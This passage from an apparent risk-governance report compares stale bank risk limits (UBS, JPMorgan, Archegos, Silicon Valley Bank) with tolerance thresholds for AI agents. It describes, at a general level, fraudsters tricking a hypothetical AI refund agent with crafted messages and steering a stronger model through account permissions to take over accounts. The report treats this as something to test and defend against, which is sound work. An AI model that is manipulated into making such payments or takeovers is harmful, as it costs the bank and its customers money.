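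The bank itself put more weight on mistakes. Its task force blamed operational errors in the new VaR model for hiding the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. In an earlier presentation, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase had conceded that the office's judgment, execution and escalation were poor, and that scrutiny had not kept pace. Naked Capitalism was harsher, calling the new model part of an effort to cover up the breaches.

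These explanations can both be true. A model can contain honest errors, and people hoping for a lower number are less likely to look for an error that lowers it. Either way, a board needs to see the results of both the old and new models for the same portfolio on the same day.

A bank can also have a good reason to change its measure. In early 2008 UBS stopped including its American mortgage holdings in VaR because it no longer considered VaR adequate for assets it could not easily sell. Its VaR fell from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, according to Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. UBS was probably right about the measure, and it published the change and the reason. But a director who looked only at VaR would have seen risk appear to fall by more than half because the bank had changed what it counted. Investors face the same difficulty, and the Congressional Research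 Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* recorded concerns that JPMorgan might not have adequately disclosed the risks when it reported its own change.

JPMorgan had several warnings. By February, one group of breaches had reached about 270% of the permitted amounts. An e-mail of 17 April recorded that the portfolio had been over one limit for 71 days and now exceeded it by 1,074%, putting it at almost twelve times the permitted amount. Another risk model had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual figure, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The office also had no limits that would have forced it to diversify.

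Managers were already ignoring breach alerts, so another trigger based on breaches would have given them one more to ignore, unless it had sent the matter directly to the board. A trigger tied to the model change might have done more. Reported risk had halved in a day while the portfolio stayed about the same, and a director could see that this was odd without knowing anything about derivatives.

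### Stale limits or weak discipline?

There is a good case that most of this has nothing to do with outdated limits. Valukas told Congress that Lehman's models had calculated its risk accurately and had shown that it was taking too much. Managers had the right procedures and chose to ignore them. If that is the problem, a bank needs managers who will obey its limits, and a procedure for revising those limits may only give managers a more respectable way to exceed them.

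The argument about discipline is mostly right for Lehman, although people inside the firm disagreed about how good the warnings were. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, Lehman employee Vincent DiMassimo wrote that the risk appetite measures had not signaled clearly enough that the firm was taking too much risk for its capital. DiMassimo also wrote that the risk function lacked authority and that the business side dominated decisions, which supports the argument. The stress tests are harder to explain by poor discipline, because managers who had obeyed every limit would still have received loss estimates that left out commercial property.

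The argument fits UBS badly. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed the bank, or that risk staff had recognized the danger and ignored it. They trusted their controls, but even perfect compliance with the VaR limit would not have stopped UBS from accumulating the $50 billion, because the holdings used up very little of that limit.

The JPMorgan case is the most awkward one for the argument that boards should revise stale limits. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, called one of the limits that the portfolio had breached "old and outdated" when she agreed to raise it. The analysts who wanted a new VaR model made a similar complaint about the old one. So people justified loosening a limit by calling it stale when its breach was a valid warning of risk.

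Drew may have been right that the limit was old, but that doesn't show whether the correct figure is higher or lower. A person who calls a limit stale should be able to name the assumption that is no longer true and show how correcting it leads to the new figure. The bank with the refund agent could do this when fraud raised the agent's error rate, because the same calculation with the new rate gave a lower limit. A manager whose only new fact is that the bank has reached its limit hasn't identified such an assumption.

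When staff question a limit, the timing is also useful evidence of why they are doing so. They are probably worried about the limit itself if they question it months before anyone comes near it, but they may well be worried about the breach if they question it in the week the breach happens.

Weak discipline and outdated limits also reinforce each other. When staff know that nobody has reviewed a limit for years, they find it easier to treat a breach as a technicality. After enough such breaches, they may stop distinguishing the limits that matter from the rest. Regular reviews are therefore useful partly because they give staff reason to take the limits seriously.

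### The same three faults in an AI limit

All three banking faults could affect the refund agent's limit of 1,000 refunds a day without anyone breaking a rule.

The bank could repeat UBS's mistake by classing the agent as "supervised". Suppose it does so because a clerk checks one refund in 50, or 20 a day, and suppose its monthly risk report lists only unsupervised agents. Like the protection on UBS's securities, the check covers only 2% of the exposure. If fraud pushes the share of wrong refunds to 10%, the agent makes 100 wrong payments a day and the clerk catches about two of them. At £100 each, the other 98 cost the bank £9,800 a day, and its risk report omits the agent that made them.

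A model's name can mislead in the same way as a credit rating, because it stays the same when somebody builds a better scaffold for the model. If a bank approved an agent by its model's name, the approval would appear to cover the stronger version too.

Raising the limit as exposure grows would look like good customer service. The agent reaches its daily limit of 1,000 refunds by mid-afternoon, the remaining customers wait until the next morning, and the head of customer service asks for 1,200, then 1,450, then 1,740. Each request is modest and seems reasonable to anyone who has seen the queue. After three increases the limit has risen by 74%, as Lehman's did. Even at the original 2% error rate, the expected loss is now £3,480 a day, or £1.27 million a year, more than the £1 million the board agreed to tolerate.

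The bank might also be leaving an exposure out of its total, as happened with Archstone. Perhaps a second agent pays refunds for the insurance business, and staff don't count it because it is still a pilot, even though its mistakes cost the bank money from the first day.

To illustrate the JPMorgan fault, suppose the bank adopts a new test of the agent's accuracy, and the measured error rate falls from 2% to 1%. The usual calculation now permits 2,000 refunds a day for the same expected loss of £2,000, and everyone involved could sincerely describe the higher limit as a recalibration. But if the agent is no more accurate than before and only the test has become easier, the bank will actually lose £4,000 a day, or £1.46 million a year.

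Boards will probably face this last fault more often with AI than with trading. A bank can keep a VaR model for years, but AI tests go out of date quickly, as METR's and Anthropic's did. Organizations will therefore have to replace their measures regularly, and replacing one shouldn't be suspicious in itself.

One safeguard is to run the old and new tests on the same agent for a while to see how much of the change comes from the test. This works as long as the old test still separates good agents from bad ones. Once an agent gets nearly everything right on the old test, the comparison is of little use, and the bank has to judge the new test without it.

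### Limits without a history

In one respect, banks had an easier problem than organizations facing abrupt changes in AI capabilities, because the banks had data. Anyone at UBS could have looked up years of prices for mortgage securities and asked what would happen if the market stopped being calm. Staff considered harsher assumptions for their risk models but discarded them as unrealistic. The bank got into trouble because it chose data from a calm period and trusted it too much.

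A price history also lets a bank discover its mistake fairly soon. With a 99% VaR, losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in a hundred, or less than once in an average quarter. In the first quarter of 2008, UBS's losses exceeded its VaR on 11 days, which was enough to show that the model was wrong, even without a theory of the mortgage market.

A new AI capability offers nothing comparable. Claude Mythos Preview usually passed expert-level hacking tests that no model had passed until a year earlier. A bank that relied on that earlier record of failures, as UBS relied on its five calm years, would have put the risk near zero. The record was accurate, but it covered models that were about to become obsolete.

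Testing can replace only some of the missing history. Suppose the bank sends its refund agent 300 fraudulent messages and the agent resists them all. If the true success rate of such messages were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the bank can't confidently rule out that rate. The same level of evidence against a rate of 0.1% would require about 3,000 messages without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to messages like those in the test. Fraudsters will keep changing their messages until one works, whereas homeowners did not default to exploit a gap in UBS's risk model.

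The bank can stop using the AI refund agent much more easily than UBS could get out of its mortgage positions. UBS's traders believed they could sell or hedge $50 billion of super senior mortgage securities at short notice, and discovered that they could not. However, stopping the agent helps only with the bank's direct exposure.

A limit on the total amount at stake is more valuable when there is no history to draw on, because it does not depend on an estimate of how often things go wrong. UBS had no such limit for most of its super senior business. The refund agent can pay out no more than £100,000 a day, whether its error rate is 2%, 10% or 100%.

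## What the risk appetite rules written after 2008 changed

After the crisis, supervisors wanted bank boards to write down how much risk they would accept and to check that the bank stayed within it. Few boards had done either. In 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of supervisors from ten countries, found little evidence that boards received definitive information on how their firms' risk compared with their appetite for it.

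For *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010), the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed directors, executives and business heads at 14 global institutions. It reported that none had a complete framework, and more than half had worked under their risk appetite statement for a year or less. The firms with better-developed frameworks could usually name decisions that had resulted from using them. One had left a profitable business because it did not understand the risk, and that business later caused large losses at other firms. Another had halved its stock of subprime assets before the crisis. These are the firms' own accounts, and a firm that had ignored a similar statement would have had fewer examples to give.

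The FSB reviewed risk governance in February 2013 and published its risk appetite principles that November. In September 2014 the American OCC turned a supervisory programme it had begun in 2010 into written "heightened standards" for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The FSB relies on national supervisors to apply its principles, but the OCC can take action against a bank that falls short of its standards.

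### What the texts require when conditions change

| | FSB principles (2013) | OCC standards (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| How often | The board "regularly" reviews the bank's risk and limits, at no fixed interval | The board or its risk committee approves the risk appetite statement at least once a year |
| On what events | The framework adapts to changing business and market conditions | Sooner than a year if risks are volatile, or if strategy, risk profile or market conditions change materially |
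| Who acts | The chief executive, risk chief and finance chief develop the statement, and the board approves it | Independent risk staff design and update the framework, and the board or its risk committee approves it |
| Stress tests | Where applicable, tests show which events might push the bank outside its appetite or capacity | Limits take account of stress tests where appropriate |
| Breaches | The risk chief promptly tells the board and chief executive about material ones | The bank ranks breaches by severity, explains in writing how it will resolve them, and attaches consequences |

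These provisions would have helped at the three banks in the previous section. Lehman Brothers' directors, for example, would have had a right to prompt notice of a material breach.

The provision most relevant to stale limits is the Financial Stability Board's principle that a risk appetite statement should record the key assumptions behind a bank's strategic and business plans when the bank's board approved them. A later reader can then see what the bank's board believed. But an assumption can be too small for a business plan and still matter a lot to a limit. The invented bank's business plan might mention faster customer service, but it probably wouldn't mention that the bank expected 2% of the AI agent's refund money to go to the wrong people. The principles require limits to be based on "forward looking assumptions", but they don't require anyone to record those assumptions or check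 them later.

The FSB also expected measurable limits to stop a bank from unknowingly exceeding its risk capacity as market conditions change. This works if the measurements reflect the change. The refund agent's limits are measurable, but its expected loss rose fivefold without breaching them.

The OCC is more specific about timing. Under its standards, risk staff should update the framework at least annually, and as often as needed to address emerging risks and other internal and external factors. A jump in AI capability clearly fits that wording, but the standards don't specify how large a change has to be to require an update, how quickly the bank has to respond, or whether the old limit stays in force in the meantime. A bank could comply by noting an AI announcement in April and discussing it at the annual review in December.

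If AI's cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, they grow almost sixfold between annual reviews.

### The American rules in 2026

OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for the agency's standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, and asked how to make the standards less prescriptive. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), the change was expected to reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. The agency's list of bulletins, OCC (2026), showed no final rule by 2 December 2026, so the $50 billion threshold apparently still applied.

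In the spring of 2026 the OCC also rescinded its separate guidelines on recovery planning, the plans that large banks make for surviving severe stress. Under those guidelines, banks were expected to identify triggers, which are indicators of stress that staff must always escalate when they are reached. The triggers were meant for financial trouble, but the same technique would suit a change in AI capability.

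Examiners also have a narrower mandate. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported that the two agencies had directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* described this as a turn away from concerns about process and documentation. There is a reasonable case for the change, since good documentation doesn't prevent a bank from losing its depositors' money. But failing to record the assumption behind an AI limit is a documentation problem until losses occur, so American boards may hear less from examiners about outdated limits and will have to look for them themselves.

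### What banks and directors thought of the frameworks

Before the FSB finalized its principles, it received a set of papers from Tapestry Networks (2013), a firm that convenes discussions among bank directors. The firm had spent a year talking to almost 40 directors and risk executives from 20 global banks, and to 25 regulators and supervisors.

It concluded that a bank's risk appetite should stay the same through the economic cycle, while the figures beneath it move with market conditions. In this report's terms, such a bank recalibrates often but rarely restates its risk appetite. This makes sense for a cycle because earlier conditions return. A bank that tightens its lending limits in a recession can loosen them in the recovery. AI capability, however, has so far only gone up. If the invented bank cuts its agent to 200 refunds a day because fraudsters have a stronger model, it can't expect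 them to go back to the weaker one. It can restore the old limit only by improving its defences or persuading the board to accept more loss.

The participants disagreed about how useful numbers were. One executive warned that putting a figure on operational risk makes people look at the figure and ignore everything else, which creates "the fiction of control". Another remarked, "We had limits before the crisis. Guess what? They didn't work." The OCC's examiners now assign AI to several risk categories, including operational risk, so the warning applies to AI limits too. Still, without figures, the board would not see that the refund agent's error rate had jumped from 2% to 10%, which is the best evidence the bank has that its limit is out of date.

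The banks' trade association, the Institute of International Finance, also argued that a framework should have continuity, in *IIF Response to FSB's Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (Portilla, 2013). It said the FSB's draft was too prescriptive about which executive does what. It also objected that the draft measured a bank's risk profile only after subtracting hedges and other protection, and asked the FSB to include the gross figure. The final text includes both the gross and net figures, though others may have asked for the same change. UBS's risk reports had shown only the net figure.

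### Evidence on whether the frameworks worked

*Risk Appetite Frameworks* (November 2014), by the accounting firm PwC and the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers (IACPM), is the largest published survey of these frameworks. They sent a questionnaire to 78 institutions, of which 60 were banks and the rest insurers and development banks, and interviewed 43 of them. 60% of the institutions called their enterprise-wide framework "leading" or "highly developed", and only 20% rated it less than adequate.

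The ratings were much worse for smaller business lines, such as credit cards or car loans, where 60% of institutions considered their frameworks less than adequate. Staff at that level apply the daily limits, so the frameworks were weakest where a limit is most likely to become outdated. In at least three-quarters of the institutions, business planners had little or no part in developing, implementing or monitoring the framework. A planner who gives an AI agent more work might therefore never meet the person who calculated the agent's limit.

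The survey is weak evidence that frameworks reduce losses. PwC and the IACPM did not compare the ratings with later losses. Respondents were typically in charge of building the frameworks they rated, and nobody verified their answers. Banks had also rated themselves too generously for the 2009 review. They reported that their practices were fully or partly in line with recommendations, but supervisors found that they could not show the improvements needed.

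European supervisors kept finding gaps in banks' risk appetite frameworks. In a June 2016 statement on governance and risk appetite, the European Central Bank told large banks to extend these frameworks to non-financial risks, including information technology risks.

Academic studies offer better evidence on losses, although they measure something slightly different. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk function. Those with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better share performance during it. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks performed better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief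 executive.

These correlations could arise even if risk officers had no effect. Suppose there are 100 banks, 60 run by cautious people and 40 by bold ones. In a crisis, 5% of the cautious banks and 25% of the bold ones fail, whether or not they have a strong risk officer. Cautious people tend to hire strong risk officers, so 50 of the 60 cautious banks have one, compared with 10 of the 40 bold banks. About 8% of the banks with a strong risk officer then fail, compared with 20% of the others. A researcher who can't observe caution could wrongly credit the risk officers with the difference.

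There is some evidence for a persistent trait of this kind. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) found that banks that did badly in the market crisis of 1998 also tended to do badly in the one that began in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled extensively for factors such as a bank's size and past results, but a bank's culture is hard to measure. I read these studies as evidence that an independent risk officer probably helps. They do not show whether revising limits helps, because none of them measured how often a bank revised its limits or why.

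### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Two later failures show what happened to limits at banks that had these frameworks. Credit Suisse's chief risk officer was among the people Tapestry Networks consulted. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion on the collapse of one client, Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report that July.

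Archegos traded mostly through swaps. Under these contracts, Credit Suisse paid Archegos any gains on a set of shares, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse any losses. If the shares fell, Archegos might be unable to pay, so the bank held a deposit called margin. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% of the position to 7.5%, and it fixed the amount when each trade began.

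A hypothetical trade shows why it mattered that the deposit was a fixed amount. A client takes a $100 million position and deposits $7.5 million. If the shares fall by 10% and the client can't pay, the bank loses $2.5 million after using the deposit. Suppose instead that the shares double first. The bank pays the client the $100 million gain, and the position is now worth $200 million, but the deposit is still $7.5 million. If the shares then fall by 10% and the client can't pay, the bank loses $12.5 million, five times as much, even though the terms are the same.

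Credit Suisse estimated how much it might lose if Archegos defaulted, and capped that "potential exposure" at $20 million. By April 2020 the estimate was more than ten times the cap, and by August it was above $500 million. Staff doubted the estimate and preferred to use losses in a stress scenario, but Archegos was over that limit too.

A Credit Suisse committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no firm deadline for fixing its margin. In February 2021 the bank asked Archegos to accept margin that would move with the risk, which would have required about $1.27 billion in extra deposits. Archegos put off the discussion, and the committee did not return to the subject until March. In the last two weeks or so before Archegos defaulted, the bank paid it $2.4 billion in gains and let it add to its positions.

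Paul, Weiss concluded that the bank had risk systems and that they had detected the danger. The margin was out of date because the bank had set it before the positions became much larger and riskier. The exposure limit worked as a warning, but nobody faced consequences for exceeding it.

The staff who distrusted the exposure estimate may have been right. If so, they could have proposed a new limit, but a senior manager would have had to approve a figure some 25 times as high. No one had to make that decision because the breach was left open.

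### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, published a review the following month. The bank's parent company had grown from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and had put much of the new money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the review, the parent company had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

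In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by changing its model to assume that depositors would leave their money there for longer. This matters because cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

A hypothetical bank has $10 billion of capital and a rule that a one-point rise in interest rates may not cost it more than 20% of that capital. Such a rise would reduce the value of its $100 billion of bonds by about $5 billion. If the bank assumes that its $90 billion of deposits will stay for two years, the deposits gain about $1.8 billion in value, and the net loss is 32% of capital, which is over the limit. If it assumes four years, they gain $3.6 billion and the net loss falls to 14%, so the bank meets its limit without selling any bonds.

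The Federal Reserve found the new assumption poorly supported. Rising rates usually make depositors leave sooner, and the bank had little history on such recent deposits. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. When it failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run, it found more sources of funding, but it also made the tests' assumptions less conservative.

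Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its customers had withdrawn less than $20 billion over more than a week. A stress test based on the worst previous run on record would have assumed that Silicon Valley Bank had far more time to respond than it did.

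The previous section said that anyone who calls a limit stale should name the assumption that is no longer true. This case shows a weakness in that test, because Silicon Valley Bank could name one and had a study of its deposits, by a consultant and its own analysts, to support the change. So a bank also needs someone with no stake in the answer to check the evidence, and its board needs to see both results, as JPMorgan's board needed to with the new risk model.

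These two cases show that a bank can set limits, measure its risks and report breaches, yet still carry on as before. They are not enough to conclude that the post-2008 frameworks failed, because investigators study banks that collapse and rarely those where somebody noticed a breach and cut the position. The OCC also supervised neither bank, so its standards, which call for consequences when a bank breaches a limit, did not apply to them. Those standards cover a national bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size today, but under the $700 billion proposal they would no longer do so unless the OCC decided that the bank's risks warranted it.

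### Applying this to AI limits

The FSB's idea of recording assumptions would be more useful if organizations wrote them next to each limit. For the refund agent, the entry might read, "2% of refund money goes to people not entitled to it, according to tests before launch." For the 30-day repair limit, it might read, "Attackers need about 25 days to build a working attack." When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a director with the repair entry at hand could have asked whether attackers still needed that long, without knowing anything about software. Given what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, the entry should also name who may change the assumption, and that person should not be the head of the business that wants a higher limit.

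Stress tests need to go beyond the historical record, because a new capability has no record. One way is to start from the limit and work out what would breach it. This is close to what the FSB asked for when it wanted banks to understand which events might push them outside their risk appetite. The refund agent pays out at most £100,000 a day, and the board tolerates £1 million a year in wrong refunds, or about £2,740 a day. Even if human clerks made no mistakes, the agent would use up the whole tolerance at an error rate of 2.7%. The bank launched it at 2%, so it can see that it has little room without predicting what fraudsters will do next year.

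The repair limit leaves no margin, since it already uses all 5 days of exposure that the board accepted. If attackers get any faster, the bank will exceed that exposure. A backwards test doesn't show how likely that is. A bank with hundreds of limits would still have to judge which one an AI system is most likely to break first.

A bank can attach a consequence to every breach more easily with its own AI than with a client like Archegos. Software can block the 1,001st refund of the day, so nobody has to confront an important client. The bank could also decide in advance that if the error rate in a monthly check exceeds 2.7%, the agent's daily limit falls to 200 refunds until the chief risk officer approves a new figure.

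Repairs are harder, because a bank can't disconnect its payment system every time an engineer misses a deadline. If the consequence is too disruptive, managers will waive it, and after a few waivers the limit will be about as ineffective as the $20 million cap on Archegos. Some of the banks Tapestry Networks spoke to used two levels of limit for this reason. Risk staff reviewed breaches of the lower limit, and the board discussed breaches of the higher one. For a late repair, breaching the lower limit might require a named executive to accept the risk in writing for seven days, and breaching the higher one might require the bank to shield the system from the internet.

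Managers who expect real consequences for a breach will ask for higher limits to begin with. Supervisors raised this worry in the same discussions, asking how much "head room" the lower level gave to risk-takers. A bank can't remove this incentive entirely, but a manager who wants more room has to ask for it before the breach and explain why the recorded assumption allows it.

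## What a tolerance threshold can be tied to

A board has four main choices for what an AI risk limit should measure. A *technology-indexed threshold* depends on how a system works or which class it belongs to, such as "generative AI" (software that produces text, images or code) or models trained with a certain amount of computing. A *capability-indexed threshold* depends on what tests have shown a system can do, however its developer built it. A *permission-indexed threshold* depends on what a system may do without human approval. A *consequence-indexed threshold* depends on how much harm the organization is willing to bear, whatever causes it.

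The hypothetical bank with the refund agent could use any of the four to decide when its board must review the risk of wrong refunds.

| Tied to | The board reviews refund risk... |
|---|---|
| Technology | before the bank uses any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train |
| Capability | when any model, whoever runs it, can trick a copy of the refund agent into paying in more than 5% of attempts |
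| Permission | before any software may pay out more than £100,000 a day without human approval |
| Consequence | when the bank expects to lose more than £1 million a year on wrong refunds, whatever the cause |

(An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The figure of 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, comes from European law.)

### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer releases a small model, trained with 10^24 operations, that can do everything last year's largest model could do with 10^26. Under the technology clause, the board had to review refund risk before the bank used the large model, but staff can give the same work to the small one without telling the board. A capability test would show that the two models are equal.

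The capability clause has a gap here too. If last year's largest model could already trick the refund agent in more than 5% of attempts, the board held its review then, and it doesn't have to hold another when a small model reaches the same success rate. But the small model may run on an ordinary computer, so many more fraudsters can afford it. The permission clause requires a review only if somebody lets the small model pay refunds. That seems right for the bank's own use, but it doesn't cover use by fraudsters. The consequence clause works if risk staff notice that fraud has become cheaper and raise their forecast.

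In the next case, a bank gives an existing model more authority. For a year, the model has drafted refund decisions and a clerk has approved each one. The bank then lets it pay up to £250,000 a day without approval. Its training and test results are the same as before, so neither the technology clause nor the capability clause requires a review. The permission clause requires one before the change, even if nobody knows the model's error rate. The consequence clause should as well, because a 2% error rate could lose the bank £5,000 a day, or about £1.8 million a year. But if risk staff believed the rate was 1%, they would forecast a loss of about £910,000 and the board would not be told.

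In the last case, fraudsters use a model that the bank has never bought. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 warning from the OCC, a US bank supervisor, that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for attackers and making attacks on banks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

The technology clause doesn't apply, because the bank doesn't use the model. The board could extend the clause to every model, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months. The board would then be reviewing refunds constantly, mostly for no reason. The permission clause doesn't apply either, because the refund agent's authority is unchanged. The cap of £100,000 a day still limits the loss.

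The consequence clause works, but probably late. When the share of wrong refunds rises from 2% to 10%, the bank loses an extra £8,000 a day, so it could lose £240,000 before a monthly check reveals the change. Only with the capability clause can the board learn of the change before the first loss, and only if the bank can test the model or find a published test close enough to its own use. A small lender without access to Claude Mythos Preview had to rely on what Anthropic and the AI Security Institute published.

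### How training-compute thresholds age

Lawmakers have used technology-indexed thresholds more than any other kind for the most capable models, and the EU's AI Act shows why they are attractive. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, including after an alert from a scientific panel. The law's threshold is therefore tied to capability, and training compute is a stand-in that a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model.

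A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. More developers train ordinary models above it as hardware gets cheaper, and better training methods make it possible to build dangerous models below it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given level of capability falls, ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. If the requirement falls threefold each year, developers can reproduce the ability with less than 10^25 operations after about 25 months. If it falls sixtyfold, they can do so in less than 7 months. The estimates are too far apart to predict when a computing threshold will stop covering models with a given ability, but even the slowest rate is fast compared with most legislation.

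Developers can also get more out of a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with only 10^24 operations might match it by making many attempts or reasoning for longer before it answers. Ansari found that the European, American and British thresholds all ignored this additional computing. Another method is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one and keeps much of the large model's performance (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025).

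California tried to close part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning. Counting fine-tuning probably changes little, because it typically uses less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It would therefore push a model over the threshold only if the model was already very close.

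SB 53 uses technology to decide which developers it covers, but it defines the harm it is meant to prevent by its consequences. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. An earlier draft also defined "dangerous capabilities", but legislators folded that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

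California's legislators recognized that a threshold tied to company size or the frontier could miss dangerous models. In the findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. European law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, which should be a better arrangement. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and the Commission had not committed to one.

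A compute threshold is still useful to a regulator because it is easy to apply, hard to dispute, and can be checked before a model is released. Ansari criticizes these thresholds at length but would keep them as a first screen for models that need closer attention. They are much less useful to a bank, which buys most of its AI from suppliers that may not publish how much compute they used. A bank can also test a product on its own customers' requests before using it.

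### The gap in the American model-risk guidance

A threshold can also become outdated because it depends on a category of software. On 17 April 2026, ten days after the Mythos announcement, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risk of models, in the older sense of programs that turn data into estimates. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple rule-based software, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

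Suppose the bank considers three programs for deciding refunds. The first follows fixed rules, such as paying every claim under £20 from anyone who has been a customer for five years. The second calculates a statistical score for how likely each claim is to be false. The third is a generative AI agent that reads the customer's message and decides. The bank could authorize any of them to pay £100,000 a day, but the guidance covers only the one that calculates a statistical score.

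The exclusion is defensible for a supervisor because detailed advice on AI agents might be wrong within a year. The guidance is also not binding, and the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI. The exclusion becomes dangerous if a bank copies the guidance's scope into its own rules. If the bank's policy requires independent checks only for "models" as the guidance defines them, the bank can replace a statistical program with an AI agent and no longer have to run those checks, even though it knows less about how the agent will behave.

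American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that every existing department, from procurement to internal audit, would have to update its assumptions for machines that act without being asked. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that examiners had begun to ask about AI in every routine examination without waiting for new guidance, covering topics such as governance, suppliers and kill switches.

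A category can also be too broad, as the AAA rating was before 2008. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) calls this under-classification. "Generative AI" is also too broad, because it covers both a program that drafts internal memos and one that moves customers' money.

### The argument for tying tolerance to capability

AI developers mostly favour capability-indexed thresholds, and a bank might want to follow them. The argument has four premises:

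1. The harm an AI system can do depends on what it is able to do.
2. An organization can measure this before the harm happens.
3. A given level of capability keeps leading to about the same amount of harm.
4. When a system crosses the line, the organization can do something useful about it.

Harm depends on permission as much as on ability, as in the OCC's comparison of a simple payment agent with an advanced drafting model. This is the best objection to the claim that harm depends on ability, but what a permission allows also depends on who or what holds it. Suppose the bank lets an agent update customers' phone numbers and send password-reset codes. With a weak model, these are routine chores. A fraudster could take over an account by steering a stronger model through both, even though the permissions are the same. Attackers' own models operate without the bank's permission. So harm depends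 largely on ability for indirect exposure, but only partly for direct exposure.

Measurement is a weak point because tests of the strongest models have become imprecise, but a rough measurement can be good enough if it leads only to a review. Suppose a board review costs the bank £20,000 in staff time. A false alarm then costs as much as two and a half days of undetected fraud at £8,000 a day, so the bank can set its threshold low and accept several false alarms a year. It could tolerate fewer if crossing the threshold shut down a service that customers rely on.

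The premise that a given capability keeps leading to about the same harm is much harder to defend. Suppose the board decides that it can't tolerate models that turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within one day. Such models leave the bank exposed for 29 days per flaw if it takes 30 days to repair flaws, but for only one day if it takes two. The exposure differs by a factor of 29 even though the models' capability is the same. Harm also depends on prices, since the 50-step fraud became profitable once attempts were cheaper.

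The link between a capability threshold and harm needs to hold only until the next review. The bank could give the threshold an expiry date and work out the link again whenever its defences or attackers' costs change. But because the threshold has to be recalculated each time the bank improves its defences, it is an estimate of when a given level of harm becomes likely, rather than a statement of how much harm the board will accept.

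A capability threshold suits a developer because it can withhold its own model if the model crosses the threshold, but a bank has no control over the models criminals use. If the bank's board wrote that it would not tolerate attackers having a certain ability, attackers anywhere in the world could breach that tolerance, and the bank would have no way to get back within it.

The bank can change its own defences, but only within limits. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, told the Financial Stability Board in July that patching alone would not deal with the full range of cyber risks, and that immediate repairs are sometimes infeasible or create operational risk. The association has an interest in avoiding strict deadlines, but its concern about operational risk is reasonable because a hurried update can break a payment system. The threshold should therefore come with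 an action that the bank has checked it can take, such as shielding certain systems from the internet until engineers have repaired them.

Together, these replies give good reason to use capability to decide when a board should review its tolerance, but little reason to define the tolerance itself by capability, mainly because the same ability can cause very different amounts of harm.

### What the Comptroller's framework would classify

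In its November framework for examiners, the OCC suggests that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, by "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the decision the bank has handed over) and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The OCC adds that a bank could strengthen its controls as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase.

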